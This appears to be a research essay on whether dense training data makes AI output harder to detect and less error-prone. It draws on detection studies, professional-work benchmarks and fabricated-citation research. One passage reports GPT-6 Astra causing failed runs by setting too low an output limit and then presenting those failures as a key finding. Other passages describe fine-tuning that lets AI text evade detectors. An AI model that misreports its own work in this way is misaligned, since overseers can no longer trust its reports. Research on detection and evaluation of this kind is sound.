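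To make the task harder, the researchers paraphrased some of the AI articles. For the last 60 articles, they also gave o1-pro a guide to the clues the readers had been using and told it to avoid them. The readers' majority vote was still right on all 60. Four other readers, who did not use models for writing, judged only the first 60 articles. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5, but their results were close to guessing. They identified 57% of the AI articles and also labeled about half of the human ones as AI.

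Journalism is surely a data-rich genre, so the success of the five frequent users is evidence against premise 1, read as a claim about authorship. Their explanations suggest why they did so well. About half mention vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", and over a third mention sentence structure, such as listing exactly three items. Other common clues were flawless grammar and quotations in which every expert speaks the same way. Someone named Emily or Sarah appears in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. A model that simply reproduced the patterns of real journalism would not use these names so often, and training on more news articles would probably not have fixed this.

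Detection software also picked up patterns that different models share. Pangram caught every o1-pro article except some of those written with the guide, even though Pangram says its training data at the time contained no o1-pro text.

But this was a small group, and its members were not equally reliable. One of the five took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written with the guide. The models are also from 2024. More importantly for oversight, the readers were experts in AI writing, not in the subjects of the articles. Russell and colleagues chose the articles partly because reading them required no specialized knowledge. A cardiologist who never uses a chatbot might identify AI text about cardiology no better than the four inexperienced readers did, while an experienced copywriter might spot it at once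 without understanding the medicine.

### Comparisons between languages

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people who research or work with language models to judge text in their native languages. The texts came from 16 collections in nine languages. In most tasks, readers saw a human text and an AI text side by side and had to pick the human one, so guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy was 87.6%.

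Readers got some of their highest scores in languages with an enormous amount of text. They scored 99.8% on English peer reviews, 98% or more on answers from a Chinese question site, and 100% on Russian news. Their lowest score, 50.1%, was on tweets in Arabic dialects. Text in the dialects is much scarcer than text in standard Arabic, and readers scored 93% and 100% on two collections of Arabic news. This runs against the claim that AI output is hardest to tell from expert work where training data is densest.

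The tweets were a different kind of test, though, because they are short and offer few clues, and the reader saw them one at a time, without a human text for comparison. One person judged all 900, in four regional varieties of Arabic, and probably did not know all four equally well. For Gulf tweets, this reader recognized 81% of the human ones but only 29% of the AI ones, and so usually answered "human". English tweets of the same length might have been just as hard, so the result counts only weakly against the claim.

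The Vietnamese data allow a better comparison, with 600 examples each from Wikipedia and the news, judged in pairs. Accuracy was 80.3% on news and 50.7% on Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of Wikipedia text to its ubiquity in training data. This comparison is the best support for the claim in their study because the language and the task are the same, but they did not measure how much of each kind of text was in the training data. Encyclopedia entries also have a neutral tone and a standard structure, so the effects of density and rigid form are again hard to separate. Kazakh Wikipedia was easier, at 79.7%, which fits the density explanation because Kazakh has less text online, although different people judged it.

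The Italian results suggest that extra training in a language can make a model's writing harder to tell from human writing. The same reader judged news by three models and scored 99.7% against Llama 3 405B, 100% against GPT-4o and 88% against Anita. Anita, with 8 billion parameters, is far smaller and less powerful than the other two, but its developers had fine-tuned it for Italian.

Prompting also made AI text harder to identify. When the readers wrote new prompts that asked for concrete details and less formulaic structure, average accuracy fell to 72.5%. The models' training had not changed, so much of what had made their writing recognizable was a default style that users could change with a prompt. Some signs remained, including a lack of local cultural detail and, in the tweets, irrelevant hashtags and misplaced optimism.

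Automatic detectors' performance shows no consistent pattern with the amount of text available in a language. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), average scores out of 100 were highest for Arabic, at 85.6, and lowest for Russian, at 80.5. Russian has far more text online than Arabic, so this order fits the claim, but a five-point difference between two languages is weak evidence. *DetectRL-X* grouped languages by complexity, not by amount of text, and found differences of only about three points between the groups.

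Other detectors do worst in languages where AI writing is not necessarily more convincing. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) tested 18 languages and found that two widely used methods, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, largely failed on scripts such as Arabic, Greek and Chinese, and on Latin-script languages with many accents, such as Czech. Both methods rely on the probability a model assigns to each token. In these languages, the software splits words into smaller fragments and the probabilities become unstable. A detector can therefore fail because it processes the language poorly, even when the AI's writing is awkward.

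Machine translation can be hard to detect in both data-rich and data-poor languages. In a data-rich language, a good machine translation may differ little from a human one. According to *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026), the problem in data-poor languages is inconsistent signals rather than weak ones. A detector may find plenty of oddities there, but the quality of machine translation varies so much by language, subject and system that clues from one setting often fail in another.

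### Training a model on one author's books

Existing fields differ in more than the density of their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of density. An experiment could isolate it by adding text to a model's training data and measuring what changes. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) came closest to such an experiment, although its subject was copyright.

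In one study, 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programs and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each passage, the writers and the models received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the content to include.

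The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had ordinary GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt, and trained each copy to produce its author's excerpts from the descriptions. They excluded from the training data the original passages that the writers and models had to emulate, and checked that the new passages did not copy the books.

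Readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The same 28 writers served as expert readers, never judging their own work, alongside 516 general readers with college degrees. Readers chose which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The table gives the odds of choosing the AI passage relative to the human one, so values above 1 favor AI.

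| Readers and question | AI with samples in the prompt | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

When the AI was only prompted, the experts strongly preferred human work, while general readers thought the AI passages were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages for quality and style. The experts' preference on quality was modest. The researchers estimate from their model that an expert would have a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage for quality, compared with 74% for style.

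Fine-tuning affected automated detection even more. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones (3%), each written by a different fine-tuned copy. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any human passage. The fine-tuned passages were rarely flagged even though ordinary GPT-4o had corrected their grammar and awkward phrasing at the end.

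These results support premise 1 in one respect. Training a model further on an author's text made its output far more like that author's, and far harder to identify as AI, than putting 20 excerpts in the prompt did. If the same holds for professional fields, a model trained further on cardiologists' reports could pass as a cardiologist much more easily than a general assistant could.

But the amount of text seems to have mattered little. The collections ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami, and their size had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the AI passage or to how much fine-tuning improved on prompting. If density were the main cause, authors with more books should have been easier to imitate. This finding applies only to readers' preferences. Almost every passage went undetected, so there was little variation in detection to explain.

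The amount of training also varied less between authors than the number of books did. The researchers trained the models once on the works of Murakami, Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro and Salman Rushdie, who had written the most, and three times on everyone else's. Murakami's model went through 22 books and Tulathimutte's through the equivalent of six, which is less than a fourfold difference. Repeating a book is not the same as adding a new one, but the small difference makes this a weak test of whether more text helps.

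Fine-tuning may have worked mainly by removing the model's chatbot style. Before fine-tuning, the number of clichés in a passage accounted for 16% of the link between its detection score and the experts' dislike of it. Afterwards that share was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Two books of good prose may be enough to remove the chatbot style, in which case 20 more would add little. One way to test this would be to fine-tune a model on Murakami and then ask it for passages in Atwood's style. If those also escaped detection, the more likely reason would be that the model had lost its chatbot style, rather than that it had learned a particular author's.

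Pre-training could still explain much of the result. The authors were famous, so GPT-4o had probably already trained on a good deal of text by or about them. Fine-tuning may have brought out an existing ability, as five sample passages seem to have done for scientific prose in Epoch AI's test. If so, a general assistant is easy to identify in data-rich fields only as long as nobody tries to change how it writes. In this case, the fine-tuning and writing cost a median of only $81 per author.

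## AI work judged against professionals' work

If premise 1 holds for quality as well as authorship, professionals should rate AI work closest to their own in the fields with the most text. Several studies compare AI work with professionals' work, but none measured training density.

### How GDPval compares work

The broadest comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 well-paid, mostly computer-based occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real pieces of their work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished work, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The main results come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Half of the 220 would take a professional five hours or more, and the longest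 would take 100 hours.

Other professionals in the same occupation graded the results. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and ranked them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. To measure how often graders agreed, the researchers scored each verdict *H* as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders, calculated as the average of 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|, was 71%. Two graders choosing winners at random would reach 50%. The verdicts are therefore informative but noisy, and with only five tasks per occupation, small differences between occupations mean little.

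The graders may also have known which work was AI. The researchers removed models' names from the files but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders who distrust AI would have marked such work down, and enthusiasts might have rated it higher.

In those first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. About seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% on the same measure for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human writing about nursing or wholesale trade can hardly have grown much in that time, so most of the improvement probably came from other sources, such as post-training and better tools. Better prompting also helped, as GPT-5's win rate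 rose by five percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its layouts and avoid wordiness.

Graders considered structure, style and appearance as well as accuracy, so a win does not mean that the work was correct. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and stood out for its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 stood out for its accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that attractive layout probably influenced the graders, since over 80% of the deliverables were PDFs, Excel files or other non-plain-text formats. Models did much worse on plain text. This is some evidence against premise 1, because language models train on far more plain text than finished slide decks. However, plain-text deliverables tend to come from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause.

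Patwardhan and colleagues then asked other professionals to rate how bad GPT-5's losing work was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% for catastrophic failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new grader thought the model's work was better after all. This second review covered only losing work, so if the first graders had overlooked a dangerous dose in a winning care plan, it would not have been caught. GDPval measures how good professionals think the work is, and doesn't measure how often the work contains errors or how often graders miss them.

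### Sectors and task length

In the 2025 results, the strongest models came close to matching professionals in government, retail trade and wholesale trade. In some other sectors, every model had a low win rate.

This order does not look much like a ranking by training density. Government might rank high on density, because public bodies publish many laws, reports and forms. Retail is harder to place, since the web is full of product pages and reviews but has few store managers' internal plans. Wholesale trade should rank low, because its sales forecasts, customer accounts and price negotiations mostly stay inside companies. Journalism and software would probably rank near the top, because journalists publish most of what they write and programmers share a lot of code.

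Sectors are also a poor unit for this comparison because they group very different kinds of work. GDPval's government sector includes recreation workers and police supervisors, and its information sector includes journalists, film editors and audio technicians. Training on millions of news articles may not enable a model to edit film.

Task length had a clearer effect, with win rates highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and declining steadily as tasks got longer. In any subject, a longer task gives a model more instructions to follow and more chances to make mistakes. Training data density could still play a part, because the web has many short answers but few complete two-week projects published with the client's request. Patwardhan and colleagues report sectors and task lengths separately, so it is unclear whether models did well in government because of the subject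 or because the tasks there were shorter.

The tasks also came with unusually complete instructions. In a side experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

A second test, the Remote Labor Index, shows how much the choice of tasks matters. It uses real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, 3D design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The same model won or tied 84.9% of the time on GDPval. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best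 score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that building designs and videos involve little text, so thin training data would produce weak results there. That may be part of the explanation, but the projects also differ from GDPval's in the files they require and in what evaluators demand, and nobody has separated these effects.

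### Good work and closed-book knowledge

Professionals may rate a model's work highly even if the model does not know their occupation's rules well. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tests that knowledge directly, with 480 multiple-choice questions about 116 occupations, based on passages from regulators, licensing boards and professional associations. One question asks how much anesthetic gas a veterinarian should allow in the air. The answer, from US workplace safety guidance, is at most 2 parts per million over one hour.

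Fifteen models answered from memory, without web search. Each question had six options, so guessing would give 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 62.4%. To keep the questions hard, the researchers discarded any that three smaller models could all answer.

Nine occupations appear in both ORQA and GDPval. Krishnan and colleagues sorted them by GDPval win rate into high (at least 50%), middle (25% to 49%) and low (under 25%). The table compares these groups with the fifteen models' average accuracy on ORQA.

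| Occupation | GDPval group | ORQA accuracy | ORQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisors | High | 64.2% | 8 |
| Lawyers | High | 42.2% | 6 |
| Real estate sales agents | High | 32.6% | 3 |
| Industrial engineers | Middle | 94.1% | 3 |
| Mechanical engineers | Middle | 67.5% | 8 |
| Software developers | Middle | 65.9% | 3 |
| Financial managers | Middle | 57.0% | 3 |
| Real estate brokers | Middle | 28.4% | 9 |
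| Nurse practitioners | Low | 82.8% | 4 |

Models' legal work is in the high group, even though they answered fewer than half of the legal questions correctly. They answered most of the nursing questions correctly, but graders usually preferred the human nurse practitioners' work. Across the whole table, average ORQA accuracy is lowest in the high group, at 46%, compared with 63% in the middle group and 83% for the one occupation in the low group.

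The five models evaluated on both tests rank similarly on each, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But models do not necessarily have strong knowledge of the occupations where their work is rated well.

One explanation for this is that the models could apply a legal provision without having memorized it, because a GDPval task often supplies the documents a lawyer would work from and OpenAI's models could also search the web. Search made a large difference in ORQA too, raising the leading models' scores to between 78% and 80%. A less comforting explanation is that lawyers favored well-organized memos without checking every provision cited. Both could be true, and finding out would require checking each legal statement in the winning memos.

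The comparison is also very small, with only six legal questions, so each counts for 17 percentage points. The averages include old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap between lawyers and nurse practitioners is large enough to be interesting, but establishing it would take many more questions.

Neither column follows a plausible order of training data density. Software developers, whose field has an enormous amount of public text and code, are in GDPval's middle group, below real estate sales agents. Sales agents and brokers share much of the same literature but are in different groups. Elsewhere in ORQA, GPT-5.4 got 8% on the questions for physicists, while even the small model Qwen 2.5 7B got every question for butchers and meat cutters right. There were only three or four questions for each occupation, but people have surely written more about physics than about butchery. The amount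 of training data about a particular rule may matter more here than the amount about the field as a whole.

Krishnan and colleagues also divided the occupations into desk jobs and hands-on jobs. Desk jobs presumably generate far more text, yet average accuracy was almost the same, at 48.1% for desk jobs and 47.6% for hands-on jobs.

They came closest to measuring training data when they tested for memorization. They compared each model's performance on questions based on documents from before and after its training cutoff. Fourteen of the fifteen models did at least as well on the later documents, which suggests that they had not simply memorized the passages. This is weak evidence against an effect of density, though, because a new document can restate a rule that is common in the training data. More than half of the questions also had no usable date, and only three were based on documents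 from after GPT-5.4's cutoff.

Difficulty can also vary widely within one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for choosing subjects by their share of the economy. The researchers' own test has 206 tasks in 11 areas where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, biology, finance and law. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026 with only 19.3%, and the researchers describe the legal and finance tasks as extremely difficult. This is partly because these tasks are graded pass or fail by default, so a nearly perfect contract can score zero. The legal literature is the same for both tests, yet law is one of the models' better fields in GDPval and one of their hardest in GDPx.

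### AI models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, the research organization that tested the AI detectors, has also tried to automate its own jobs. This is a useful case because AI research is heavily written about and much of it is free online. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the researchers gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

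The researchers graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In the first round, described in October in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. In the second round, in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task.

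In a pilot experiment from the first round, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Many runs did fail, so a reviewer would have found the mistake only by asking why.

The "no task" result leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues had removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI's standard is also stricter than GDPval's, so their scores are not comparable. GDPval counts a model's work as a success if it is at least as good as one professional's, even if both are flawed, while Epoch AI requires the work to meet every item on a list.

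Still, if dense training data were enough for expert quality, models should have managed some of these tasks. In the first round, they did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on designing informative experiments or interpreting results. All of this work is about AI, so the amount of text the field has produced is unlikely to explain the difference. A better explanation is how clearly each task defines success.

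Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar limit in machine learning. They asked models to invent a training technique that would match the gains from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. Machine learning is a data-rich field, but the models' training data didn't include the paper's technique, and text about earlier techniques evidently didn't make up for that.

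### How to isolate training density

The video game *Slay the Spire* and its sequel offer a small example of a better comparison. The original is nearly a decade old, so models have had plenty of text about it to learn from, while the sequel came out only in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest level and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest level is easier, so it helps to compare the model with top human players, who win about 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel. The model won a fifth as often as they did in the original and over a third as often in the sequel. Having less text about the sequel did not seem to hold it back, although some of what it knew about the original probably carried over.

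A similar test of professional work could keep the type of task the same and vary how much text exists on the subject. For example, a model could write guides to eviction notices under California and Wyoming law, with the same instructions, length and kinds of source documents. Researchers would use an open model and count how often its training data discusses each state's rules. Housing lawyers from each state would also write guides, because one state's law may be easier to explain. An editor would put all the guides in the same plain format, and other lawyers would then compare them without knowing who wrote them.

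If premise 1 is right about quality, the model should do better against California's lawyers than against Wyoming's. The result would be more convincing if researchers also trained a second copy of the model without most of the text about California housing law. If that copy's California guides got worse while its Wyoming guides stayed the same, training data density would be the most likely cause. But training a large model twice would be expensive, and a model small enough to train twice might write poor guides for both states.

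A separate team should also check every legal statement in the guides, with more time than the graders had. This would show whether the guides that lawyers preferred were more accurate, and how many errors the lawyers missed in each state.

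## How factual errors vary with the amount of training data

According to Premise 3, nothing that accompanies dense data makes up for weaker review. The most obvious possible exception is a lower error rate, since reviewers cannot miss errors that a model doesn't make. Mathematics and experiments both suggest that models make fewer errors about things that appear often in their training text. But this is much clearer for individual facts and topics than for whole fields, and frequent text also causes some errors.

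### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a base model, which has had no post-training, gives false answers about arbitrary facts. A fact is arbitrary if no pattern connects it to other facts, so a model cannot work it out. Birthdays are the standard example. The limit depends on the singleton rate, the share of statements in the training text whose fact appears nowhere else in it. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

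The one-off birthdays matter because they can be used to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text, even if the model has memorized every one-off. Suppose the text contains 1,000 birthday statements, of which 200 are one-offs. A statement picked at random has a 20% chance of being a one-off, which means that the other 999 never give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same kinds of sources would be in almost the same position, so about 20% of new statements would concern birthdays that the text lacks. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

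If the model is then asked 1,000 birthday questions, with each person coming up about as often as in the sources, about 200 questions will concern birthdays that were not in the text. For these, the model can only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It does guess, because pre-training rewards it for resembling its training text, and people who write about someone's birthday usually give a date. Even if it answers the other 800 questions perfectly, it will get about 199 of these 200 wrong, or 19.9% of all the questions.

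The full result allows for chance and for imperfect training. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of training statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/*w* and the share of its own answers above that threshold. In a calibrated model, *δ* is zero.

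With only 1,000 statements, the third term is larger than 1, so the formula sets no minimum error rate. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18% for a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the true minimum can't be much higher than 18%.

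The proof assumes that the training text contains no false statements, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that each question comes up as often as it did in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The restriction to arbitrary facts matters more for professional work. A pharmacologist can often predict some of a new drug's side effects from its class, and a model may learn to do the same, so the limit does not cover that kind of knowledge.

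Some errors have little to do with how rarely something appears in the training data. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, though the word almost certainly appeared in its training text. Models process text in fragments of words, which makes letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets the answer right by spelling the word out first.

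A field's singleton rate is also different from its training density. A large field might have 10 million statements of arbitrary facts, 3 million of which appear only once, while a small field has 10,000 statements that repeat the same 200 facts. The singleton rate is 30% in the large field and close to zero in the small one, so a base model could easily make more errors in the large field. Biography may resemble the large field, because its literature is vast but many people's details appear in only one obituary. The theorem therefore does not imply that data-rich fields have low error rates.

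Post-training can break the link between one-off facts and errors, because the limit applies only to models that stay calibrated. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it is poorly calibrated (its *δ* is large). If post-training taught the birthday model to decline 150 of the 200 questions it cannot answer, about 50 wrong answers would remain. To decline the right questions, the model would need some internal signal of which birthdays it lacks. Post-training can also increase errors by rewarding guesses. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

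### Fabricated citations on familiar and obscure topics

Citations are a good test of whether error rates fall as training data gets denser, because they have much the same form in every field and anyone can look up whether the cited paper exists. The studies below measure models' error rates but not how many errors a reader would miss, and all of them use proxies for training density.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025. They chose three mental disorders that differ in how familiar the public is with them and how much research exists: major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance). For each disorder, they requested a general review and a specialized one on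 digital treatments. They then searched several databases for all of the reviews' 176 citations.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialized review | Fabricated, both | Real citations without any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% | 64% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% | 60% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% | 29% |

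GPT-4o fabricated the smallest share of citations on depression in both the general and specialized reviews, as the density explanation predicts. Even for depression, though, the share of real citations without errors fell from 76% in the general review to 50% in the narrower, specialized one. The two less studied disorders fit that explanation less well. Researchers have run about a dozen trials of digital treatments for binge eating and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder, yet GPT-4o fabricated 46% of the citations in the specialized review on binge eating and 24% in the one on body dysmorphic disorder.

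There was only one review for each combination, so a single bad review can produce a result like that. Citations in the same review are also not independent, so the 176 citations provide less evidence than 176 independent ones would. The difference between depression and the other two is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence is too weak to rank the other two.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations that ten small and mid-sized models wrote without search. Software looked for each citation in three scholarly databases and could not confirm 26.6% of those in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser did not measure the models' training data, but this order plausibly runs from the densest to the sparsest, because AI researchers post much of their work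 online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

However, the matching was strict. Naser estimates that 58% of the unconfirmed citations were probably real papers with some details wrong. Counting these as real would cut the overall rate from 42% to 17%. The figures for the four fields use the strict count, so part of the gap between AI and structural engineering could exist because databases record computing papers more completely.

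Naser also varied the age of the papers within each field. When prompts asked for important recent advances, 74.1% of citations failed the check, compared with 55.0% when they asked for the most influential papers on a topic. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Older influential papers have had more time to accumulate mentions, and some recent ones may have appeared after a model's training ended.

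Both figures are well above the overall 42%, probably because the overall figure includes prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. If the figures for the four fields also include those prompts, they understate how often the models make errors when answering from memory.

### Forty fields of computing

The largest of these comparisons, *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models on 40 fields of computer science. The models produced 331,809 usable citations, and half were invalid, meaning the researchers' software found no source with a closely matching title. The rate of invalid citations ranged from 28.8% in computation and language, the field that studies language models, to 80.2% in digital libraries.

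Those two extremes fit the density explanation, but much of the ranking between them does not. The rate was 57% in artificial intelligence and 60% in software engineering and in cryptography and security, all of which have very large literatures. In computational complexity, a much smaller field, it was 32%. One model, Grok 4, got every citation in artificial intelligence wrong, but without it the average there would still be about 54%.

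The prompts may explain part of this. Each named a representative paper and asked for related references. In data structures and computational complexity, the real works that models cited most often were standard textbooks. In networking, where 73% of citations were invalid, the most common real one was a narrow paper on routing traffic through satellite networks, which was probably the example in the prompt. A model asked for 30 references related to such a paper has little to draw on, however much people have written about networking. If so, the results reflect the amount of training data on the paper's topic more than the amount on the field as a whole.

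The prompts also demanded an exact number of references and forbade apologies, so the models could not decline. A model that could recall only ten suitable papers when asked for 30 had to invent the other 20. The rates therefore reflect forced guessing, and users who accept a shorter list should see fewer invented references.

The rate of invalid citations rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. This is consistent with more errors where training data is sparser, but the models wrote the dates themselves. A model that tends to put recent dates on invented papers would produce the same pattern whatever it had learned about real ones. Naser's comparison of recent and influential papers is better evidence because the prompt set the period.

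### From fields to individual papers

The theorem is about individual facts, so comparing individual papers tests it more closely than comparing fields. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) used a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often it appears in training data. GPT-4.1 was asked to recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 records it produced, 15 were completely correct, 68 described real papers but got some details wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist.

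An invented paper has no citations, so the best evidence comes from the real papers. Niimi used software to measure how similar each of 81 records for real papers was to the true record, on a scale where 1 is a near-perfect match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75, and on the fitted line a tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2 to the score. Going from 10 to 100 citations therefore raises the score about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes a hundred times as many new citations.

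Niimi also estimated two thresholds, at roughly 100 and 1,000 citations. A longer paper on the same 100 records puts them at about 90 and 1,248, which refines the first estimate but does not test it independently. The lower threshold is the midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve. The upper one is the citation count of the least cited paper in the near-perfect group, so GPT-4.1 can still make errors on papers above it. It gave the wrong year, journal and last author for a paper with 12,218 citations, for example, and the record scored only 0.816.

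Niimi's longer paper also shows that models need more repetition to learn some parts of a citation than others. Titles and first authors became more accurate starting at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journal names improved only from about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the count. People often mention a famous paper by its title and first author, but they rarely give its volume and page numbers outside a reference list. A single citation can therefore combine well-learned details with guesses that look no different.

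In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found similar unevenness in 108,000 references from nine models with downloadable weights. When a prompt asked for 15 references, no model got the authors right more than 14% of the time, though the best got 40% of titles right. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then dropped sharply, which is consistent with models tending to list the best-known papers first. Citation style made no significant difference.

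### How much higher would the miss rate have to be?

The undetected-error rate is the error rate times the miss rate, the share of errors that reviewers miss. The last column shows how many times higher the miss rate would have to be on the better-documented subject before more errors went undetected there than on the other subject.

| Comparison | Error rate, better documented | Error rate, less documented | Miss rate must be higher by a factor of |
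|---|---|---|---|
| Depression and body dysmorphic disorder (Linardon and colleagues) | 6% | 29% | 5.0 |
| Language processing and AI, and structural engineering (Naser) | 26.6% | 50.1% | 1.9 |
| Influential and recent papers (Naser) | 55.0% | 74.1% | 1.3 |
| Computation and language, and digital libraries (Xu and colleagues) | 28.8% | 80.2% | 2.8 |
| Artificial intelligence and computational complexity (Xu and colleagues) | 57.3% | 32.2% | 0.6 |

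To cancel the benefit of denser data on depression, reviewers would have to miss five times as large a share of the fabricated citations there as on body dysmorphic disorder, which is a large difference. If they missed more than a fifth of those on body dysmorphic disorder, fewer would get through on depression even if reviewers caught none there. Factors of 1.3 and 1.9 are much easier to reach, so in those comparisons a moderate difference in vigilance could cancel the benefit. The last comparison shows no benefit from denser data, and more errors would get through in artificial intelligence than in computational complexity even if reviewers missed a somewhat smaller share of them.

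So Premise 3 looks weak for contrasts as sharp as the one between depression and body dysmorphic disorder, but more plausible for broad fields. These ratios come from citation errors, though, and could be quite different for diagnoses or legal arguments.

### Differences between models, and the effect of search

Error rates can depend more on the model than on the subject. In Naser's test, they ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a wider spread than between the four fields. Xu and colleagues recorded 14% for DeepSeek's model and 95% for one of Tencent's. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) used two OpenAI models to write papers on the same 42 topics. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

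Newer models do not always have lower error rates. The error rate Naser measured fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many citations as GPT-4o-mini to the same prompts, perhaps because post-training had made it more selective. The confirmed papers it cited had a median of 1,036 citations, while a typical paper in these fields has between 50 and 100. A model can lower its error rate by sticking to famous papers, but it then leaves out lesser-known work that a specialist would include.

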